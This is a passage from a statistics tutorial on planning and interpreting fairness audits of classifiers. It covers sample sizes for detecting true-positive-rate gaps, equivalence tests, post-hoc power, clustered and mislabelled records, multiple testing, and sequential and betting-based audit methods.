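A larger comparison group helps only up to a point. Return to TPRs of 0.79 and 0.68, and let the group with the higher TPR grow:

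| Actual positives in the group with TPR 0.79 | Actual positives needed in the group with TPR 0.68 |
|---|---|
| 249 | 249 |
| 500 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 159 |
| 10,000 | 143 |
| Unlimited | 142 |

The last row gives the smaller group's share of the requirement, $7.85\,p_2(1-p_2)/(p_1-p_2)^2$. If the auditor can find only 100 actual positives in that group, she cannot reach 80% power to detect this gap, however much data she has on the other group.

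### Dividing the sample between groups

An outside auditor often has to pay for every labelled record, so she will want to spread a fixed budget well. Singh and colleagues work out how. They test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance $\delta$, which may be zero, and they plan for a presumed true gap $\tau$ larger than that. Let $w$ be the share of the $n$ records that come from group 1, and $\sigma_g^2$ the variance that one record from group $g$ contributes. The required total is

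$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{(\tau-\delta)^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_1^2}{w}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{1-w}\right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w = \sigma_1/(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)$. Each group's share of the sample should thus be proportional to its standard deviation, a rule that survey statisticians call Neyman allocation. With that choice, the total becomes

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})(\sigma_1+\sigma_2)}{\tau-\delta}\right)^2.$$

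For TPRs, $\sigma_g^2$ is $p_g(1-p_g)/\gamma_g$, where $\gamma_g$ is the share of the group who are actual positives. A group with a small share of positives therefore needs more records.

The tutorial applies the second formula to a classifier that predicts from American Community Survey data whether someone earns more than $50,000. It compares white people (TPR 0.79) with Black people (TPR 0.68), who make up 7% of the records. The table gives the variance for each measure and the total sample needed for 80% power with no tolerance. In the formulas, $s$ is the share of the group predicted positive, and $t$, $v$ and $u$ are the rates named in their rows.

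| Measure | Variance per record | Presumed gap | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate $s$ | $s(1-s)$ | 0.09 | 855 |
| TPR $p$ | $p(1-p)/\gamma$ | 0.11 | 1,379 |
| True-negative rate $t$ | $t(1-t)/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.03 | 6,540 |
| Precision $v$ | $v(1-v)/s$ | 0.06 | 4,364 |
| Negative predictive value $u$ | $u(1-u)/(1-s)$ | 0.003 | 846,671 |

Negative predictive value is the share of negative predictions that are correct. The last figure is huge because the presumed gap is only a third of a percentage point, and Singh and colleagues warn that the numbers only illustrate the method. The first two rows are more useful to compare. Testing TPRs takes 1.6 times as many people as testing selection rates, even though the presumed gap is larger. With equal gaps it would take more than twice as many, because the TPR test uses only actual positives.

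The figure of 1,379 people agrees with the 249 actual positives per group calculated earlier. If the share of actual positives is the same in both groups, it implies that about 36% of the people are positives, or about 496 in total, compared with 498 for two equal groups. Optimal allocation barely improves on an equal split here because the two standard deviations are similar.

Sampling the population in proportion requires more than four times as many people, about 5,900 if 7% of the sample is Black and the share of positives is again the same in both groups. Nearly all of them are white, and their records add little because the smaller group still needs about 149 actual positives.

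Neyman allocation minimises the total number of records, though, which isn't always the auditor's goal. It requires about 265 Black actual positives, compared with 149 under proportional sampling. If majority records are free and minority records are scarce, she should use all the majority records she has. If the groups' records differ in price, the best allocation samples each group in proportion to its standard deviation divided by the square root of its price per record.

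Singh and colleagues test a one-sided hypothesis, since they suspect in advance which group fares worse, but they use the two-sided value 1.96. Their test therefore has a false-alarm rate of 2.5% instead of the stated 5%. With the one-sided value of 1.645, the factor of 7.85 falls to 6.18, and the auditor needs roughly 1,090 people instead of 1,379, about 21% fewer. If she collects all 1,379 and runs the one-sided test at the 0.05 level, her power is about 88%.

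### The price of a tolerance

A tolerance $\delta$ increases the number of actual positives a test needs, because the formula divides by the square of $\tau-\delta$. With TPRs of 0.79 and 0.68, a one-sided test needs 196 actual positives per group to show that the gap is above zero and 659 to show that it is above 0.05.

Showing that a classifier is fair also takes a lot of data. If both TPRs are 0.80 and the tolerance is 0.05, an equivalence test needs about 1,097 actual positives per group for 80% power, nearly as many as the ordinary test needs to detect a five-point gap. If the true TPRs are 0.80 and 0.77, which is still within tolerance, it needs about 5,200 per group.

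Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026) make the same kind of calculation for cancer models in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*. They call a model fair if the ratio of the two groups' TPRs lies between 0.80 and 1.25. In their main scenario, both TPRs are 0.75, a quarter of patients have the condition and a quarter belong to the disadvantaged group. An audit then needs about 1,200 patients for 80% power. This number rises to about 2,600 if the disadvantaged group is a tenth of the patients and falls to about 900 if it is half.

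They also vary how common the condition is:

| Share of patients with the condition | Patients needed | Actual positives among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 300 |
| 25% | 1,200 | 300 |
| 10% | 3,100 | 310 |
| 1% | 30,700 | 307 |

The number of patients varies fiftyfold while the number of actual positives stays nearly the same. But 300 positives are enough only because the margin is so wide. If one group's TPR is 0.75, the margin allows the other group's TPR to be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.94.

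How the auditor states the margin also affects the sample size. Applying the same limits to the ratio of miss rates raises the number of patients needed from 1,200 to about 11,100, because when one group's miss rate is 0.25, limits of 0.80 and 1.25 allow the other's to range only from 0.20 to 0.31. In one of the paper's examples, a study of 4,230 patients with colorectal cancer had high power to show equivalent TPRs and essentially none to show equivalent miss rates, although each rate is one minus the other. Stating the tolerance as a difference avoids this problem, since a five-point gap in TPRs is also a five-point gap in miss rates.

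### How audits compare with these numbers

Published audits often fall well short of the sample size they need. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) audited clinical risk models for 16 diseases on synthetic data, grouping patients by 15 attributes, such as race and insurance, and by three combinations of attributes. The median subgroup had 308 patients, the smallest had 30, and 54 of the 78 subgroups had fewer than 500. They report that detecting a five-point gap with 80% power takes about 8,000 patients per group, and none of the subgroups was close to that size.

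The table behind that reference number contradicts itself, however. These are four of its rows, with a recomputed last column:

| Patients per group | Power for a gap of 0.05 (printed) | Smallest detectable gap (printed) | Smallest detectable gap implied by the printed power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15% | 0.046 | 0.152 |
| 4,000 | 45% | 0.023 | 0.076 |
| 8,000 | 73% | 0.016 | 0.054 |
| 12,000 | 88% | 0.013 | 0.045 |

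If 1,000 patients per group can detect a gap of 0.046 with 80% power, their power for a gap of 0.05 must be higher than 80%, but the printed figure is 15%. This mismatch would arise if the gap column counted every patient as an actual positive and the power column counted only about one in eleven, though the paper doesn't give enough detail to confirm it. At 8,000 patients per group, the printed power is 73%, and the column suggests that 80% takes about 9,500.

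The reference number is still reasonable for the benchmark's rarest disease. By the formula above, detecting a difference between TPRs of 0.30 and 0.35 takes 1,374 actual positives per group, or about 8,100 patients per group if 17% have the disease. The number is too high for more common diseases. The printed detectable gaps are far too optimistic for planning an audit of TPRs.

Later in the paper, Roy and colleagues take a better approach and calculate a detectable gap for each attribute from the actual positives in its smallest subgroup. The gap is 0.15 with 149 positives in the smaller sex group, 0.33 with 30 in the smallest age group, and 0.60 with nine in the smallest racial group. Combining race and insurance leaves three positives in the smallest subgroup and gives a detectable gap of 1.02, which is impossible because two rates can differ by at most 1. Ferrara and colleagues mapped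 the same situation for selection rates as a "no-power" zone.

The average gap across age groups was 0.113, and the test was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. The detectable gap was 0.33, almost three times the observed one, so the lack of significance does not show that the models treat age groups equally.

The same problem arises in real hospitals. *P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model that warns staff when a child in intensive care is about to deteriorate. Over 90 days, the model detected 83% of events among white patients and 57% among Black patients. Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of 0.07, and the paper says that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". But there were only 99 events in total. Combining the published intervals for the two detection rates gives a rough 95% interval of 0 to 0.52 for the gap, and a smallest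 detectable gap of about 0.37. The paper concedes that the small number of events limited the power of its fairness tests, but its data are more consistent with a large gap than with none.

Large studies can also have too few positives. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports subgroup results for 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. The study compares AI with human readers within each subgroup, whereas an equal-opportunity audit compares the groups with each other. For such an audit, 300 positives per group would be about enough to detect a gap between true-positive rates of 0.80 and 0.70, but far too few to detect a five-point gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of radiology products, found that 67% of the datasets reported in tuberculosis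 detection studies risked being too small for an analysis by sex.

### Power after the test

When a test doesn't reject, it is tempting to check whether it had enough power by putting the observed gap into the formula. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that this "observed power" only restates the p-value. For a two-sided z-test it is approximately

$$\Pr\{\mathcal N(0,1) > 1.96-|Z|\},$$

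which depends on the data only through $Z$. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, and any larger p-value gives less. For the bank, a $Z$ of 1.62 gives 37%. That figure would have been informative as part of a plan to detect TPRs of 0.80 and 0.68. Calculated afterwards from the observed rates, it says only that the p-value was 0.105.

Among non-significant results, the one with the highest observed power has the largest $Z$, so it is the strongest evidence against the null hypothesis. People who use observed power tend to argue the opposite, that a non-significant result supports the null hypothesis more strongly if the power was high.

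*Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, Heimel and Cui, 2025) compares two results from medical trials, where a ratio of 1 means no effect. The first estimate is 0.86, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.91, and the second is 1.00, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01. Both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%. Yet the first result gives almost no information about the effect, while the second rules out any effect larger than about 1%.

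*KAISEN* uses observed power under another name. It divides each attribute's observed gap by its smallest detectable gap and calls the attribute "underpowered for its own observed effect" if the ratio is below one. Since the detectable gap is 2.80 standard errors, this ratio is roughly $Z/2.80$, and a ratio below one means that the observed power is below 80%. The paper's finding that the ratio predicts significance better than the raw gap is therefore not very surprising. Twelve of the 15 attributes were labeled underpowered, but seven of those twelve were significant for all 16 diseases. The calculation also treats both groups as if they were as small as the smallest one, which exaggerates the standard error.

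Power can also be calculated for a fixed gap instead of the observed one. Selvaraj and colleagues did this with their five-point tolerance, and treated a power of at least 80% as enough to support a conclusion of no meaningful disparity. This calculation describes the design, because it doesn't depend on the observed gap, but Hoenig and Heisey object to using it to interpret the result. Suppose an auditor declares a classifier fair whenever the test is non-significant and the power for a five-point gap is at least 80%. The large lender, with 100,000 actual positives per group and a gap of half a point, would fail because its gap is significant. As the data become more precise, the observed gap has to be smaller to pass. A test of fairness should instead allow a larger observed gap, up to the tolerance, as an equivalence test does.

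Once the auditor has a confidence interval, she should use it, rather than the smallest detectable gap, to decide which true gaps remain plausible. The bank's test had almost 90% power for a gap of 0.25 and did not reject, but she can't rule out a gap of that size because her 95% interval runs to 0.27.

So the report of a finished audit should give the number of actual positives in each group, both TPRs, and the interval for the gap, compared with the tolerance. It can also include the planned power and detectable gap, labelled as part of the design. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit (2026)* recommends much the same and calls a subgroup "unresolved" if its sample is inconclusive. It suggests collecting more data, merging small groups, or adopting a policy that doesn't depend on statistical significance. Merging is the riskiest of these, since it can hide a gap that affects only one of the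 merged groups.

If the auditor collects more data, the gap she has just observed may be a poor guide to how much she needs. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) agrees that observed power can't explain a single non-significant result, but points out that an estimate too noisy to judge a finished study is just as noisy for planning the next one. In its example, an interval for the effect corresponds to power anywhere from 6% to 99%.

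To detect its observed gap of 0.12 with 80% power, the bank would need about 326 actual positives in group 1 and 163 in group 2, keeping the ratio at two to one. If the true gap is 0.06, which is well inside the interval, a sample of that size has only about 31% power, and the bank would need about 1,190 and 594 to reach 80%. The auditor can safely take the approximate TPRs and the share of positives from the old data, but she should plan for the smallest gap she would not want to miss.

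## Dependent records, missing labels, many groups and repeated tests

The bank's planned sample sizes assume that every actual positive is a different borrower with a correct label, and that the auditor runs only one test and runs it once. Audits often violate these assumptions, and a larger sample fixes only some of the resulting problems.

### Several records from one person

Suppose some borrowers took out several loans. If the classifier recognises one of a borrower's repaid loans, it will probably recognise the others, because the applications look alike. Let each person have $m$ actual-positive records, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the predictions for two of them. Each record then has $m-1$ partners that share some of its luck, and the variance of the TPR becomes

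$$\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{n_g^+}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

With two records per person and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the variance is 1.5 times what the ordinary formula gives. The standard error is 22% larger, so a $Z$ of 2.2 falls to 1.8 and the p-value rises from 0.028 to 0.072. The 100 repaid loans of 50 borrowers give as precise an estimate as 67 repaid loans from 67 borrowers.

An auditor doesn't need to know $\rho$ to correct for this. A cluster-robust variance adds up the errors within each person before squaring them. If person $c$ in group $g$ has $m_c$ actual-positive records, of which the classifier recognises $TP_c$, the estimated variance is

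$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat p_g) = \frac{1}{(n_g^+)^2}\sum_{c}\big(TP_c - m_c\,\hat p_g\big)^2.$$

With a TPR of 0.80, a borrower whose two loans are both misses adds $1.6^2 = 2.56$ to the sum, while two borrowers with one miss each together add 1.28. If everyone has one record, the formula gives $\hat p_g(1-\hat p_g)/n_g^+$ as before. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two groups' variances.

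That addition requires each cluster to lie within one group. A hospital usually treats both groups, so an auditor who clusters by hospital should divide each group's error by that group's number of actual positives, then subtract group 2's result from group 1's before squaring. If the classifier does unusually well for both groups at a hospital, their errors largely cancel, and clustering can make the standard error smaller.

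The test set in *Same Model, Different People* has 19,938 hospital stays by 13,998 patients with diabetes, 3,266 of whom have more than one stay. The study compared one language model's TPRs on 1,225 readmissions of women and 1,089 of men. Treating the stays as independent gave a p-value of 0.0025, and clustering them by patient gave 0.014. These correspond to $Z$ values of 3.02 and 2.46, so clustering raised the variance by about half, as in the example with two records per person.

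The 43 and 31 readmissions in the comparison by race come from only 38 and 24 patients. If no patient had more than two readmissions and the correlation were 0.5, the ordinary standard errors of the two TPRs would be about 5% and 10% too small. These errors are modest, but the robust formula may not correct them reliably with only 24 people in a group, because it relies on a large number of people. For such a small group, it is simpler to keep one random record per person and run an exact test.

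### Outcomes the auditor never sees

The bank knows whether an applicant would repay only if it granted the loan. It can therefore estimate the new classifier's TPR among people its old system accepted, but not among all applicants who would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose the old system also refused 100 applicants from group 2, and the new classifier would approve 40 of them and refuse 60. If $a$ of the 40 and $b$ of the 60 would have repaid, the TPR among all of group 2's applicants is

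$$\frac{34+a}{50+a+b}.$$

The data don't restrict $a$ and $b$ at all. If none of the 40 and all of the 60 would have repaid, the TPR is 0.31. If all of the 40 and none of the 60 would have repaid, it is 0.82. Group 1 had no refusals and its TPR is 0.80, so the gap could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.49. Sampling error doesn't cause this range, so having ten times as many applicants wouldn't narrow it.

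Any single estimate of the TPR therefore depends on an assumption about the people refused. If refused applicants repay as often as accepted ones with the same prediction (68% of those predicted positive and 32% of the others), the TPR is 0.63. But the old system may have refused them for good reasons that the new classifier doesn't take into account. To avoid relying on this assumption, the bank could approve a small random share of the people it would normally refuse and give each of them a larger weight in the estimate. Otherwise, the auditor should limit her conclusion to people the old system accepted.

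Weights also matter when some people are more likely than others to enter the sample. *Same Model, Different People* recalculated its census results with survey weights, and 4 of 96 reference verdicts changed. In one, the larger of the TPR and false-positive-rate gaps between men and women fell from 0.0515 to 0.0353, below the 0.05 cut-off. Weighting can correct for people being unlikely to enter the sample, but it can't represent people who had no chance of entering it.

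### Wrong labels and wrong groups

Labels can also be wrong. Let $e_g$ be the share of labelled positives in group $g$ who are really negative, and $f_g$ the rate at which the classifier predicts positive for them. The measured TPR then approaches

$$(1-e_g)\,p_g + e_g f_g.$$

A classifier with a TPR of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20 in both groups satisfies equal opportunity. But if group 1's labels are all correct and 10% of group 2's positive labels are wrong, group 2's measured TPR is 0.74, and the auditor sees a gap of 0.06.

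| Labelled positives per group | Expected $Z$ | Chance of rejecting equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 10.1 | practically 100% |

More data makes this false alarm nearly certain, because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. Label errors cause less bias when they occur at the same rate in both groups. If 10% of the positive labels were wrong in each group and the false-positive rates were equal, a true gap of 0.12 would appear as 0.108.

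Actual positives labeled negative drop out of the TPR calculation. If this happens at random, the auditor only loses sample size. But a hospital may diagnose a disease mostly in patients whom the classifier flagged. Suppose 100 patients are ill, the classifier flags 70, and doctors diagnose all 70 but only half of the other 30. The measured TPR is then 70 out of 85, or 0.82, instead of 0.70. If doctors follow up unflagged patients more often in one group, the groups' measured TPRs can differ even if their true TPRs are equal.

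Errors in group membership usually hide gaps. If a share $h_1$ of the actual positives recorded in group 1 belong to group 2, a share $h_2$ of those recorded in group 2 belong to group 1, and these errors are unrelated to the predictions, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1-h_1-h_2)(p_1-p_2).$$

If group labels have 10% errors in each direction, a gap of 0.12 shrinks to 0.096, and the auditor needs about 1.6 times as many actual positives to detect it. A gap of zero stays zero, so false alarms do not increase. This is no longer guaranteed if someone guessed group membership from a name or an address that also affects the predictions.

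The best remedy is to check a random sample of labels and group records by hand, separately for each group, and correct the TPRs for the errors found. If that is impossible, the auditor can calculate how many label errors would explain her result. In the bank example, group 2 has a false-positive rate of 0.32, so wrong labels in that group would explain the entire gap of 0.12 only if a quarter of the group's "repaid" labels were wrong.

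### A classifier that is not fixed

The z-test also requires that the classifier be fixed before anyone looks at the test records. Suppose the bank sets a separate approval threshold for each group so that the classifier recognises 76 of the 100 actual positives in group 1 and 38 of the 50 in group 2. The measured gap and $Z$ are then both exactly zero. But because the bank fitted each threshold to a small sample, the true TPRs for new borrowers will typically differ from 0.76 by about 0.04 in group 1 and 0.06 in group 2. The true gap therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.074, the same as the standard error of the original test. The test can't detect this gap because the sampling error is now in the thresholds rather than in the measurement.

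The test should use different records from those used to choose the thresholds. Splitting the existing data in half raises the standard error by 41%, which is a real drawback when group 2 has only 50 actual positives.

A trained model with a fixed threshold can make different decisions on different hardware. *Same Model, Different People* changed only how the computer ran the models, keeping the models, records, thresholds and audit code the same. Compared with 64-bit arithmetic, strict 32-bit arithmetic changed none of a small language model's 204,204 decisions, a common faster setting changed about 40, and an 8-bit version, of the kind companies use to cut costs, changed 3,654.

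The faster arithmetic changed no verdict under the study's planned tests, but the reduced-precision versions changed some. These were the pass-fail changes mentioned earlier, all in verdicts whose 95% interval contained the cut-off. For a larger language model, the researchers decided in advance to split the verdicts by whether their interval contained the cut-off. Two of the 5 verdicts whose interval contained it changed, and none of the other 15 did.

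This pattern does not always hold. In one task, the researchers moved the small model's threshold so that it selected a realistic share of people. The reference version then failed the test with an interval from 0.065 to 0.081, well above the cut-off of 0.05, but the 8-bit version passed. An auditor should therefore test the version that the company runs. If she can only test another version and its interval contains the cut-off, she has good reason to expect that the verdict could change.

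### Many groups at once

An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 0.05 level will probably raise a false alarm even if the classifier treats all of them equally. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

Testing only the groups with the highest and lowest TPRs doesn't avoid the problem, because choosing that pair requires comparing all the groups first. With four groups of equal size and no true gaps, the most extreme pair differs significantly about 20% of the time. *Same Model, Different People* used this kind of test and acknowledged that its p-values were too small. In one of its comparisons of stays followed by readmission, the model flagged 11 of 43 stays by Hispanic patients and 200 of 1,731 by white patients. The pooled z-test gave a p-value of 0.0050.

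The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests or, equivalently, divides α by that number. Four racial groups make six pairs, so a p-value of 0.0050 becomes 0.030, which is still significant. When slightly different arithmetic led the model to flag one fewer stay in each group, the corrected p-value rose to 0.109. Fisher's exact test gives 0.080 even without that change. The significant result relied on a normal approximation far out in the tail, with only 11 true positives in the smaller group.

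Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm to α, however the tests depend on one another. With 20 tests and α = 0.05, a p-value has to be below 0.0025 to be significant, which raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.02. To keep 80% power, the auditor then needs 1.9 times as many actual positives per group, for example about 2,080 instead of 1,091 to detect a difference between TPRs of 0.80 and 0.75. Holm's method gives the same protection with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with α/20, the next with α/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

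Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. This is the expected share of flagged groups that the auditor flagged wrongly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $k$ p-values and finds the largest rank $i$ at which the p-value is no more than $i\alpha/k$. It then flags every group up to that rank. Here are the five smallest of 20 made-up p-values, where the other 15 are all above 0.05:

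| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Without a correction the auditor would flag five groups. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four, while Bonferroni and Holm flag only one.

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, recommend this procedure for flagging groups that a model may treat badly. They prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, it controls the false discovery rate in large samples even when the groups overlap, provided that the auditor knows the target rate used for comparison. They expect this to hold when the auditor has to estimate the target, and their simulations support this. On COMPAS, they looked for combinations of race, sex and age with a false-positive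 rate more than five percentage points above average. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the method flagged nearly every group of people under 25. The same code would audit TPRs if it were run on the actual positives.

They want a stricter guarantee for certifying that a model performs adequately, because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag. Tang and colleagues reserve their strict test for formal findings of a violation. Both choices are defensible, since the right error rate depends on what happens after the verdict. Some false flags are tolerable if each flag leads only to a closer look, but the auditor should use Holm's method if each leads to a penalty.

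Cherian and Candès also construct bounds that hold for all groups simultaneously. The auditor resamples the whole dataset many times. Each time, she finds how far every group's estimated gap has moved from its original value, scales that movement by the group's size, and records only the largest. The 95th percentile of these maxima gives a common multiplier $c$, and the lower bound for each reasonably large group $G$ is

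$$\hat\epsilon(G) - c\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt{n_G}},$$

where $\hat\epsilon(G)$ is the group's gap from the target, $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single outcome and $n_G$ is the group's size. The multiplier $c$ takes the place of 1.645. Because overlapping groups move together in the resamples, $c$ is smaller than Bonferroni would require. The auditor can also look at all the bounds and then decide which to report, without invalidating them.

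Groups below a chosen minimum size, 1% of the sample in the paper's examples, get much wider bounds. At half the minimum size, the bound is four times as far from the estimate as at the minimum. The wider bounds stop a tiny group from inflating $c$ for the other groups, but auditors will learn almost nothing about tiny groups.

The guarantee also holds only for large samples. In the paper's simulations with 100 to 400 records, the scaled version of the 90% bounds held for all groups in only 81% to 87% of trials, which is more than the minimal shortfall the paper describes.

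Sometimes the groups don't exist until the auditor picks a cut-off, as with age. Trying every cut-off and keeping the most significant one is another form of multiple testing. The fluctuation test in *FairTree* handles all the cut-offs together. Applied to TPRs, it sorts the $n$ actual positives by age and follows the running sum

$$W_k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\hat Y_i - \hat p),$$

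where $\hat Y_i$ is 1 if the classifier recognises person $i$ and $\hat p$ is the overall TPR. If the TPR doesn't depend on age, the sum wanders around zero. The auditor rejects at the 0.05 level if it ever gets further than 1.358 from zero. For a cut-off at the median age, this is equivalent to requiring a $Z$ of about 2.7. For one that separates the oldest tenth, the required $Z$ is about 4.5, so the test can easily miss a problem that affects only very old or very young people.

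### Looking at the data more than once

A deployed classifier produces new records every month, and an auditor who reruns the z-test on the growing data until it rejects raises her chance of a false alarm. If equal opportunity holds and she tests at the 0.05 level after each fifth of the planned data, that chance is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each test reuses the earlier records. With ten evenly spaced tests, it is about 19%, and if she keeps testing indefinitely, she will eventually reject equal opportunity even though it holds.

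When the number of looks is fixed in advance, a higher critical value keeps repeated testing from inflating the false-positive rate. For five looks, Pocock's rule uses 2.41 each time and needs a maximum sample about 23% larger than a single test would to keep 80% power. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 at the last look, and its maximum sample is only about 3% larger. Under either rule, the auditor can stop early if the gap is large.

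Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, propose a test that allows her to look after every record and stop whenever she likes. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. At each step she takes one new actual positive from each group and bets that the classifier is more likely to recognise the person from group 1 (or, with a negative stake, the person from group 2). If $\hat Y^{(1)}$ and $\hat Y^{(2)}$ are the two predictions, her wealth is multiplied by

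$$1 + \lambda\,\big(\hat Y^{(1)} - \hat Y^{(2)}\big).$$

She must choose the stake $\lambda$ before seeing the predictions. With a stake of 0.3, her wealth grows by 30% if the classifier recognises only the person from group 1, shrinks by 30% if it recognises only the person from group 2, and stays the same otherwise. If the TPRs are equal, the bet is fair, so no strategy can make her expected wealth grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance of her wealth ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.05$, she rejects equal opportunity if her wealth reaches 20, which keeps her false-alarm rate at most 5% however often she checks.

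The number of records needed depends on the stakes the auditor chooses. If the true TPRs are 0.80 and 0.68, the best constant stake is about 0.31, and her wealth would reach 20 after roughly 165 pairs on average. An ordinary two-sided test with 80% power needs 206 actual positives per group. But she would have to know the TPRs already to choose the best stake. Chugg and colleagues start with a stake of zero and adjust it after each pair, so their test takes longer. As the gap between the TPRs shrinks, their bound on the expected number of pairs grows slightly faster than one over the squared gap. If the classifier is fair, the test usually never stops, so the auditor uses up her whole budget without reaching a conclusion.

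Experiments on credit, census and insurance data compared betting with permutation tests repeated on each new batch of records. Without a correction, the repeated tests produced far too many false alarms. With a correction, they usually took longer than betting to reject. But the correction was very severe, because it halved the significance level at each batch. This left 0.0016 for the fifth batch, while Pocock's rule for five looks would allow about 0.016. The experiments therefore don't show that betting needs fewer records than a well-planned series of z-tests. The main advantage of betting is that nobody has to plan the looks.

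The method can also allow a tolerance and handle a classifier that changes over time. When the data over-represent some kinds of people, Chugg and colleagues weight each prediction, but they then have to shrink the stakes so that one heavily weighted person can't make the wealth negative. Their bound on the expected number of records grows with the square of the largest weight.

If the budget runs out first, the auditor can draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and reject if her wealth is at least $U/\alpha$. With a wealth of 10, she would reject half the time. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but a company accused of discrimination could reasonably object that the verdict depended on a random draw.

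Betting doesn't fix dependence between records. If one borrower has two loans, the classifier's prediction for one helps predict its prediction for the other, so the second bet may not be fair even when the TPRs are equal. The auditor should settle all of a person's records in a single bet, or use only one of them.

### Auditing through queries

An outside auditor may have to pay for each query to a company's model and may see only its decisions. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) designed a test for this situation in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. After each query, the test compares the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting gap above a tolerance of 0.05 with their likelihood under the best-fitting gap below it. The auditor stops and declares a violation if the logarithm of this likelihood ratio reaches 2.77, or stops and declares the model compliant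 if it falls to −1.56.

These limits come from a classical test of two exact hypotheses, and the paper does not claim that they guarantee any error rate here. In large samples, they correspond to an estimated gap about 2.4 standard errors above the tolerance or 1.8 below it. Pocock's rule requires about 2.4 standard errors for just five looks at the data, but this auditor looks after every query, up to 4,000 times.

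The researchers tested two neural networks on each of two census datasets, 20 times each, with sex as the protected attribute:

| Data and model | True TPR gap in the pool | Violation | Compliant | Inconclusive | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, well-trained | 0.020 | 0% | 70% | 30% | 2,711 |
| ACS, barely trained | 0.009 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 1,257 |
| Adult, well-trained | 0.075 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 2,751 |
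| Adult, barely trained | 0.082 | 30% | 0% | 70% | 2,492 |

The auditor queried only actual positives, so she needed the labels before she started. On ACS, a test with a fixed 4,000 queries gave the right answer in 95% and 100% of runs. Compared with that test, stopping early saved a third to two thirds of the queries but made more mistakes or left more audits undecided. Two of the 20 audits of the barely trained model found a violation even though its gap was under one point.

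The fixed test did much better on Adult, where it was right every time, but it could not have been wrong there. It used all 3,362 actual positives in the pool, and the researchers had defined the right answer as the gap in that same pool. If women make up about 15% of those positives, as in the census example, the standard error for the wider population is a little over 0.02. A gap of 0.075 is then only about one standard error above the tolerance, so "inconclusive" is a sensible verdict.

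Access to the model's scores cut the average number of queries on ACS to 1,060 and 550, but did not consistently reduce the number on Adult. An auditor with this access tests whether average scores are equal, and equal average scores do not guarantee equal TPRs.

Any rule that stops the test when the evidence looks strong also tends to exaggerate the gap, because the auditor is most likely to stop just after a run of results in the same direction. An ordinary 95% interval computed then will contain the true gap less than 95% of the time. She should report an interval designed for repeated testing, or estimate the gap again on records collected after the test stops.
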